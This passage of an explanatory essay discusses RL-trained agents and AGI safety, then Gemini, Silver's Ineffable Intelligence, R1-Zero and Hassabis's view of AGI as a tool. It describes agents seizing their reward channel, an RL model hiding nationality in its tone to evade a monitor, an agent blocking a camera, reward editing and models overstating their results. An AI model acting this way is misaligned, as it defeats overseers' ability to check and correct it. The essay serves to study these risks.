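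The argument also needs to explain why a capable agent would be so indifferent to people. Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, standing in a queue for ice cream. An observer learns that joining the queue leads to ice cream, but that is a reason to join only if they already want some. Most people also have social drives that make them care about others and about fitting in. An RL agent has such drives only if its reward or training supplies them, and nobody knows how the human brain produces them. Language models are different because they learn to reproduce what people write, which includes a lot of ordinary decency.

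This contrast is less sharp if the essay's agents start out as language models, which Silver and Sutton do not rule out. Such agents would probably keep some human habits at first, but it is unclear how many would survive years of learning from reward. Byrnes expects the protection to weaken as RL accounts for more of an agent's behaviour.

### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers will have to solve specification gaming anyway. AlphaZero could become superhuman because nobody can cheat at Go, but an AI rewarded for writing plausible research papers would produce papers that looked good but whose ideas did not work. If so, progress would stop until somebody fixed the reward. The commenter cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025 with a reputation for specification gaming.

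Byrnes replied that a developer could get round the problem with a reward button. To have an agent earn a billion dollars, for example, the owner would press the button only after the money had arrived and a careful check had found nothing wrong. This would work until the agent could seize the button. It would not work for alignment research, because experts disagree about which arguments in that field are sound, and the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments whether or not they were sound. The commenter thought that in many fields, perhaps including alignment, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. If so, people could use carefully restricted AI systems to work on alignment before more dangerous systems exist.

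A second commenter doubted that an agent would ever learn to coerce people, because it would be too weak to succeed while it was still forming its goals, and each attempt would bring bad feedback. Byrnes compared this to predicting that AlphaZero would learn never to lose its queen and so would never discover a queen sacrifice. The comparison is fair for an agent that explores widely or plans well. However, AlphaZero could safely try millions of sacrifices, while an assistant that threatened its user and failed would probably not get many more chances.

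Another contributor suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might concede that the sketch is incomplete but argue that researchers will have time to improve it before AI can do irreversible harm. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but he objects to relying on one before anybody has found it, because RL agents can succeed commercially without it.

### An agent that intervenes in its own reward

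Even a perfect measure of what people want might not be enough. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would probably take control of the channel that delivers its reward. Like the measure of universal intelligence that Marcus Hutter developed with Legg, the argument concerns an idealised agent.

In the Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Michael Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers why nobody simply instructs the agent to make the world better. He answers that an RL program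 selects actions by their effect on reward, and that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for selecting actions that do what the sentence means.

Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience so far equally well. Its reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it. Suppose the box shows 0.6, so the agent would lose at most one step's reward, or 0.6, by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on each of the next 1,000 steps, or 400 in total. Even if it gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the expected gain is 4, which exceeds the possible loss, so it runs the test. The camera sees the 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, which rules out the box hypothesis.

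From then on the agent maximises the chance that the camera will see a 1 for as long as possible. People might move the camera, or an asteroid might hit it, so more energy can always make the camera a little safer. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent plans rationally over the long term and has to learn how its actions affect its reward.
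- It starts without a strong conviction that the box is what matters, and so takes both hypotheses seriously.
- It can test them without risking much reward.
- It can interfere with its own feedback and gain enough power to protect the result.
- It would beat people in a direct contest.

Designers might be able to make some of these assumptions false. For example, a fitness app that can only send messages has little power over its sensors. But the essay's agents would have more freedom to act, and they would plan with a world model that predicts reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss remedies, including imitating people, avoiding risk and planning only a short way ahead, but they have concerns about each.

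Learning the reward from the user gives the agent another channel to interfere with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which Legg co-wrote, explains that when an agent learns its reward function while also maximising it, a person's feedback becomes one of the things it can optimise. A fitness assistant might ask leading questions until the user settled for an easier goal. The remedy is to make the learning process "uninfluenceable", so that the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. The fitness assistant could then learn from the user's answers what they had wanted, but could not gain by changing what they wanted. Silver and Sutton do not say how their reward network would meet this condition.

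### Whether training by reward produces an agent that pursues reward

Alex Turner, later a co-author of Google DeepMind's main paper on AGI safety, argued in 2022 that RL need not produce an agent that cares about reward. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's network has just been processing rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself, but also that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, which would be a reason not to do it. Similarly, people understand that heroin is rewarding, but most do not seek it out.

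This is a good objection to the idea that a system trained on reward must, by definition, pursue reward. It applies best to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. A planner that calculates the expected reward of each option, as AIXI does, pursues reward by design, and Turner makes an exception for it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the dispute. Cohen and colleagues describe a planner, so their argument and Turner's are partly about different kinds of system. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose are closer to the planner, although their value functions would be learned estimates that could differ from the true reward.

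Language models complicate Turner's case because they are trained on text about reward before RL begins, and RL could then strengthen their reasoning about it. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though still not the default. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) provides some evidence for his view. Researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways to cheat and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward, which it did in well under 1% of trials.

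Turner's argument is less reassuring about specification gaming. An agent can recommend drumming because high step counts preceded reward in the past, even if it has no goal concerning the reward itself. Byrnes similarly expects an agent trained with a button to aim at having the button pressed, but not necessarily to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, though it would still have a reason to seize the button.

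### Google DeepMind's safety research

Google DeepMind's safety researchers were working on the same problem when the essay appeared, and the essay thanks one of them, Rohin Shah, for comments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, sets out the laboratory's approach to two dangers, misuse by people and misalignment of the AI. Legg is a co-author.

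Shah and colleagues propose to counter misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities early and restricting access to them. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should train the model well, using AI to help judge its work, and should also monitor the model and limit its access in case the training has failed. The second line matters for Byrnes's argument because it does not depend on the reward being right or the agent accepting correction. Shah and colleagues also outline how developers could combine these measures into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

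MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a more specific idea from the same group. It limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. At step i, the two methods maximise different totals:

Ordinary RL: rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what follows. At the fork with the coin and the vault, an agent that considered only the next reward would take the coin. An overseer who knows about the vault can assign an approval of 8 to walking on, and the agent will walk on. If the overseer doesn't know about the vault, the agent takes the coin.

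An agent trained this way gains nothing from preparing a trick that would succeed several steps later, unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer. Under their model of the agent's incentives, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### MONA's experiments

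In the programming task, the researchers trained models with both methods, using the same rewards for each step. The MONA models earned less reward than the ordinary ones, but their programs did better on the separate tests. During training, the MONA models also came across the trick of writing easy tests, but they did not learn to use it because the first step earned no reward for making the second one easier.

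In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary RL soon avoided the penalty but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality.

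It had learned to hide the information in its tone. It favourably described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, who was marked for acceptance in the data. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned about the "extremely low disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

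In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, so the monitor may not have caused this behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 at every step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. Pushing in one box would earn 0.9 if it took 10 steps, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both, which would earn 1.7 if it took 30 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent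 needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, but intermediate planning horizons could still give good results without the agent blocking the camera.

### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The researchers tested this requirement on loan decisions by having a fixed copy of the model complete each one and using the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary.

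MONA conflicts directly with the essay because it relies on the kind of advance judgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace with grounded rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, but add that the move was safe to reward because Go has a perfectly specified result. When a reward may be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan with a high score is brilliant or is exploiting the error.

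MONA would limit an assistant more on some tasks than on others. A doctor could approve the gym plan in January despite the tiring first weeks, so a MONA-trained assistant could still recommend it, but it would not learn to recommend a new treatment that no doctor expected to work. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that simply contains the expected answers.

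Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for much more capable agents, whose tricks people can no longer detect. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting even for the more capable agents. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad news.

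## Gemini, Ineffable Intelligence and the argument over human data

Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, have both left Google DeepMind. Sutton left before they wrote it, and Silver left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to train an agent without any human data. Google DeepMind's main product is Gemini, a family of language models whose training begins with an enormous amount of human data. Both approaches rely on RL, so the disagreement is mostly about whether an agent should start from human data.

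### How Google trains Gemini

Gemini's training has two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict material that mostly comes from people. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists web pages, code, images, audio and video. During post-training, the model first learns to reproduce good responses to instructions. Google then refines it by RL, partly with a reward model, a network that scores the model's answers.

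For Gemini 2.5, Google used more computing power for RL and relied more on verifiable rewards, which a program can calculate by checking the result, for example by running code on a set of tests. Many tasks have no such check, and for these Google also has AI models assess the answers. Silver and Sutton would call verifiable rewards grounded. The AI models' assessments are closer to the advance judgement they criticise, although a model makes the judgement instead of a person.

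Some of the RL tasks require the model to take several actions in a row or use tools such as a search engine. Google also used RL to teach Gemini to reason at length before answering, which earlier versions did not do. The model adjusts how long it reasons, up to a limit the user can set, and its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests rise when it has more time.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the score rose from 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. RL probably accounts for part of the gain, but Google also changed the network and added more code to the pre-training data, and the report doesn't separate the effects.

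Later models were trained the same way. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists similar pre-training data, followed by RL on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data still lists the same main ingredients. In this respect, Gemini is much more like the original AlphaGo than AlphaZero.

Gemini is also becoming more of an agent. *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) describes a shift from answering questions towards getting things done for users.

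### What Hassabis thinks language models lack

Hassabis does not think current language models are enough for AGI. In June 2026 he said that AI's next hurdle was to start asking questions, not to answer harder ones, according to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). He also said that letting a model read more text at once would not give it long-term intelligence. An agent needs memory, a way to consolidate what it has experienced, and protection against forgetting.

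The same month, in an interview at the Cannes advertising festival, he doubted that models could reach AGI by improving themselves through text and code alone. iFeng's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* (2026) reports his view that intelligence has to understand the physical world, which is one reason Google DeepMind builds video models such as Veo. He connected this with his research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In 2007 he and his colleagues found that patients with damage there struggled to imagine new scenes, and he now compares human imagination to a physics simulator.

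Silver and Sutton's essay also calls for long-term memory and a world model, so Hassabis shares a good part of their diagnosis. But a model that learns physics from videos is learning from recordings made mostly by people. It can learn from them that a dropped glass breaks, but it needs a simulator or a robot to try dropping the glass onto a cushion.

Hassabis was still leading the laboratory when he gave these interviews. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect and a co-author of the 2013 DQN paper, has since taken over, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

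Other people at Google picture AGI differently. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that it may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. *Reward is enough*, by contrast, had one agent maximising one reward, with everyone else as part of its environment. It would be wrong to treat either that paper or the 2025 essay as Google DeepMind's settled view of how AGI will come about.

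### Silver's company

Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. He had some experience with language models, having co-written the first Gemini paper with many others. But he told *Wired* in April 2026 that he wanted a laboratory for his own approach rather than a small part of one devoted to language models.

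That month the company raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Quartz (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the other investors. The government fund also gives the company access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers, according to Sovereign AI (2026). In June, Ineffable chose Google as its preferred cloud supplier, as Google Cloud (2026) announced. Google therefore has a financial interest in both routes.

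Silver plans to build a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, describe it as an agent that discovers everything for itself, from basic movements to major scientific ideas, "in a world built to teach it". It would have no pre-training and nobody to imitate. They hope it could rediscover language, mathematics and the laws of physics, then go beyond them.

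This requires different computing systems from those that train a language model. Pre-training sends a fixed collection of data through the network, but an RL agent produces its data while it trains. NVIDIA is working with Ineffable on hardware and software for this kind of training, and expects that the agent may also need new network architectures and training algorithms.

In September the company added six people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL, will lead its reinforcement learning. Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete, will lead its science team. These choices suggest that Ineffable may use computers to search for learning rules and train many agents together, though the company declined to discuss its plans.

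Ineffable Intelligence has far fewer results to show. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted in June that the company had no product, and the company does not appear to have published any experiments since.

A small public experiment suggests how much progress is still needed. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent from scratch on Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon exploration. The agent learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and earned 71% of the maximum return. This took 20 billion steps, or more than 600 years of play at one move a second. The network had 14 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a larger one might well learn faster. But Craftax has a score and fixed rules, and is far simpler than an environment in which an agent could rediscover physics.

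Silver's case for safety in the *Wired* interview is that people can watch how the agents behave in simulation. This is an advantage because an agent that attacks others in a simulated world hurts nobody, and its designers can change the reward before it acts anywhere else. But watching reveals only the behaviour that the simulation brings out. Other researchers found KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, for example, only by training an opponent to look for mistakes.

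### Human data as a starting point

Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* (2026) describes Ineffable's premise as "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself". This is plausible for a system that only imitates people, but much less obvious for one that starts with human data and then learns by trial and error.

Huang and Lin support the premise with AlphaGo. They write that removing the human games and learning purely through self-play raised its Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. The figures are right, but the explanation is not, because the later program also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, reached 4,858, so those games did not limit it to human-level play.

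AlphaGo Zero was even stronger than Master, which may have picked up slightly worse habits from human examples. But learning Go from scratch took only days. In an open-ended world, starting from human data could save far more time than that, and the choice between starting there and learning from scratch depends on how much.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek comes close to separating the two contributions. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from January 2025, describes a model called R1-Zero. The company applied RL directly to a language model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first showing it worked examples of how to reason. For mathematics problems, a program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.

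The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose the model gives 16 answers and four are correct. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote on the way to the correct answers.

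R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult American school contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became longer, and it learned to go back and check its steps. But the answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the version it released, R1, on some readable examples first.

This is good evidence for Silver's view that a model can learn to reason better without human demonstrations of reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model could do so without human data. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question, just as DQN learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge until it found the key. The pre-trained model could already solve enough problems for learning to begin, whereas a network with random weights would produce only gibberish.

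Some of the seemingly new behaviour may also have predated RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek's base model (the model before RL) already sometimes reconsidered its answers.

### Does RL add abilities?

A group at Tsinghua University tested this more systematically. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of the k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

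pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. RL raises the first figure to 80%, but the model then relies so heavily on one approach that the second falls to 0.

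| Attempts per problem | Base model, average | After RL, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The base model solved every problem that the RL-trained model solved, plus four more. They concluded that current RL methods mainly make a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. But training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did extend the range of problems it could solve.

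On tests like this one, the measure can count lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 63% of the problems if it had 1,000 attempts at each. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Under this stricter count, the RL-trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME however many attempts each had. But guessing does not fully explain the base model's success with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and usually found at least one valid solution from the base model, and the same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

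Longer training may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. They report that it learned to solve some tasks on which the original model failed every time. The gains were greatest where the original model had been weakest.

On the other side, Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Since a random reward contains no information about mathematics, the training must have brought out something the model already had. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families, so the effect seems to depend on what a particular model learned in pre-training.

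The dispute is partly about what "could already produce" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would solve every problem that has a written solution. An untrained AlphaZero could likewise have played a perfect game of chess by accident, but nobody concludes from this that RL taught it nothing. If training turns a one-in-a-billion success into a routine one, it has added an ability in any sense that matters to a user. Yue and colleagues' finding is important because the successes they counted were common enough to appear within a few hundred attempts.

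### Open problems and a test of invention

Test questions have known answers, so giving models unsolved problems is a better way to look for a ceiling. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row give 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid gives 180. Erdős knew of a carefully scaled grid that did a little better as n grew, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

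In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 80 years, so the model could not have copied the answer from anyone. So the claim that human knowledge is a ceiling, taken literally, is false for systems that begin with human data.

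A supporter of Silver could accept this but argue that mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because checking a proof requires no experiment and people have written down centuries of useful techniques. Language models might go beyond human knowledge in mathematics, as AlphaGo did in Go, but fail where progress depends on trying things out.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) tested something closer to that. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

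The result fits Silver's argument that knowing what people know is the "easier problem" and discovering new things is the harder one, but there are other explanations. Experiments in training networks take time and money, so the models could try far fewer ideas than a system that searches for proofs. The test covered only one invention. It also included no agent trained without human data, so it can't show that such an agent would do better.

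The most relevant comparison is DiscoRL, whose learning rule came from experience in simulated games rather than from research papers. The language models in Epoch AI's test could choose their methods more freely than the search that produced DiscoRL's rule, but they had far less practice.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

Sutton made a more basic objection in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to mimic people instead of working out what to do. He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said they have no real goal, because predicting the next word does not change anything in the world. Without a goal, nothing counts as the right thing to say, so the model has no way to learn during use that it was wrong.

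Many researchers had seen language models as vindicating Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he observed that methods that can exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models fit this pattern only partly, because they use enormous computing power but also depend on human text. He expects agents that can obtain unlimited data from experience to overtake them.

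Patel replied that the two kinds of learning can support each other. A model that has read a lot of mathematics can make reasonable attempts at a new problem, and RL can then improve them. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to build solar panels. Sutton answered that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to become attached to it, and that others using more scalable methods then overtake them. That happened in chess and Go, but it has not happened with language models so far.

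His point about goals is strongest for pre-training alone. When Gemini or R1-Zero trains on problems with a verifiable reward, it has a goal in the same sense as AlphaProof, and it gets feedback on whether its answers are correct. His complaint that language models don't learn from what happens to them is harder to answer, because the weights of most models stay fixed after release.

Sutton had said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, objected that evolution prepares an animal's brain before birth, so that a newborn zebra can run within hours. He called pre-training "our crappy evolution", a substitute for a process that is impractical to repeat. This is a good argument against expecting a blank network to learn as fast as a squirrel, but it doesn't show that human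 text is the best substitute for evolution.

Sutton has since given language models some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. He and Khurram Javed also set out what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it. They called the use of synthetic data "a big mistake".

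If they are right, this is a problem for Silver's plan too, because the superlearner is supposed to learn in a world that people have built. The builders have to decide what that world contains, as they did in XLand, and the agent cannot discover there anything they leave out. For example, a group of agents that had to cooperate might invent a language, but they would have no reason to arrive at English, so they would still have to learn a human language from people to tell anyone what they had found.

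## What Google DeepMind's leaders mean when they call AGI a tool

Silver wants to build an agent that discovers everything for itself, while Hassabis usually says he is building a tool. Hassabis's description carries more weight than most because he ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. But he uses "tool" in several ways, often in conversations where he also warns about systems that act on their own.

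### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis has addressed quite different audiences. He and Manyika published their conversation in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) is an interview for business readers, recorded at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In May he spoke to students at Stanford, and McDowell wrote up the conversation a month later. In July he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for a new body to test advanced models. Versolexis' *the hardest problem ai ever solved with google deepmind ceo* is an unofficial, undated transcript of his video interview with the journalist Cleo Abram.

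| Date | Audience | Wording | AI or AGI? | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | *Daedalus* readers | "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge" | AI | What it is for |
| Early 2026 | *Daedalus* readers | an "amazing tool to help scientists", for "the next decade or so" | AI | How to think of it for now |
| February 2026 | Business readers | "a perfect tool for science" | AI | What it is for |
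| May 2026 | Stanford students | his mission is to "build the ultimate tool for science" | AI | What it is for |
| May 2026 | Stanford students | build "our first systems as tools", which is "already AGI" | AGI | What he recommends |
| July 2026 | Governments and the public | "has the potential to be the ultimate tool" for science and medicine | AGI | What it could be for |
| Undated | Viewers of an online video | "potentially the ultimate tool" for science and medicine | AI | What it is for |

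Hassabis mostly says "AI", which covers everything from a protein predictor to a chatbot. Only two of these statements are about AGI. One is advice on how to build it, and the other is about its potential. "AGI will be a tool" is a stronger claim than any of them because it predicts what AGI will be.

### Four meanings of the word

Someone who calls a machine a tool might mean that it serves human purposes, or that it answers questions but does not act by itself. They might also mean that people can reliably control it, or that it has no consciousness or moral standing, so that nobody can wrong it. A pocket calculator is a tool in all of these senses, but they often come apart:

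| Example | Serves human purposes | Only answers | Under reliable control | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sheepdog | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Computer worm its author can't stop | Not any more | No | No | Yes |

Nearly everything Hassabis says supports the idea of AGI serving human purposes. His 2010 slogan was to solve intelligence and then "use it" for everything else, which implies a user. In the July essay he compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire. Both serve human purposes, although fire can easily get out of control.

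An agent trained by reinforcement learning can be a tool in this sense, because it can have a goal within its task and still be an instrument for the people who set the task. In the *Daedalus* conversation, Hassabis says he likes to build "tools or experiments" to test hypotheses and gives AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples. AlphaGo chose its own moves to win at Go, but its designers used it to find out whether their methods worked.

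Hassabis gives much less support to the idea of a system that only answers questions. Manyika asked him whether AI was a tool, a collaborator or something else. Hassabis replied that for the next decade or so, human experts would come up with the conjectures and hypotheses, and AI would help with number crunching, pattern matching and low-level coding or engineering. After that, he said, the systems might become "more like collaborators". Under this division of labour people choose the questions, but the machine doesn't have to be passive, since a program that writes and runs code is already acting.

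The division of labour also conflicts with Hassabis's own definition of AGI. In the same conversation he says that an AGI would have to come up with useful new hypotheses. He suggests testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he was still proposing an "Einstein Test" in October 2026. A system that passed could supply the conjectures itself. People might go on choosing the questions, but only if they decided to, because the system could do that without them.

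### A tool as opposed to a conscious being

Hassabis made his most direct statement about AGI as a tool at the end of the Stanford event, when a student asked what he did not want AI to touch. His answer was about consciousness. He feels that current systems are not conscious, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He recommended building the first systems as "intelligent tools", which he thinks is hard enough, and using them to study neuroscience and philosophy until researchers have a rigorous definition of consciousness that they could test systems against. Society could then decide whether to cross what he called a "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious.

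He is contrasting a tool with a conscious being, not with an agent. An AGI that ran a laboratory for months without supervision would still be a tool in this sense if it was not conscious. This removes much of the apparent contradiction with what he says about agents. But the remark is no assurance that AGI would be under control, because something without consciousness, such as the computer worm in the table, can still be out of control.

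His plan assumes that developers can choose whether to make a conscious machine. He told the students that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable", meaning that a system could have one without the other. If he is right, an unconscious AGI is possible, but the first one could still be conscious. Its builders would have no agreed way to check beforehand, because the definition of consciousness and the tests for it would come later, with the AGI's help. He also speaks of entities that "seem" conscious, which is different from being conscious. Developers can train a chatbot not to talk about its feelings, but this would change how it seems without showing whether it has any.

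He did not mention moral standing, and his answer does not depend on whether a machine without consciousness could still have interests that matter morally.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the usual example of the ultimate tool for science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, so a computer cannot try them all. Over several decades, structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these structures by supervised learning. Given an amino-acid sequence, it returns a predicted shape within seconds, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

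AlphaFold is a tool in all four senses. It serves biologists' purposes, and it only answers queries. A biologist who doubts a prediction can ignore it or check it in the laboratory, and hardly anybody thinks AlphaFold is conscious. Hassabis told the Stanford audience about an organisation that uses it to develop drugs for neglected diseases. The organisation's researchers no longer have to work out the structure of a protein from a parasite or virus themselves, and can start directly on the drug. People still choose the disease, design the trial and decide whether to treat anybody.

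Hassabis emphasises that AlphaFold and AlphaGo both face an enormous number of possibilities, learn which are plausible, and work towards a clear objective. In Go the objective is to win. For a protein it might be to minimise the free energy, since a folded protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape. But this objective only guides a calculation. AlphaFold receives no reward from the world, and its prediction does not change the protein or the next sequence a user types in. By contrast, a system that received a reward of 1 for every successful drug would have a reason to order experiments, to choose which patients entered a trial and to influence the people who judged the results.

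Hassabis calls AlphaFold a specialised system and distinguishes it from AGI. He said at Stanford that, ideally, researchers would have built AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they would have used parts of the technology to make further specialised systems like AlphaFold, so that the public did not have to wait for the benefits. Chatbots ended that plan by making general systems a valuable commercial product.

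In that plan, the specialised systems were the tools, and AGI still needed study. So AlphaFold's success is good evidence that AI can be a tool, but weak evidence that AGI will be one. AlphaFold became safe and useful partly because it does one thing and has no way to act.

### Agents as a practice run

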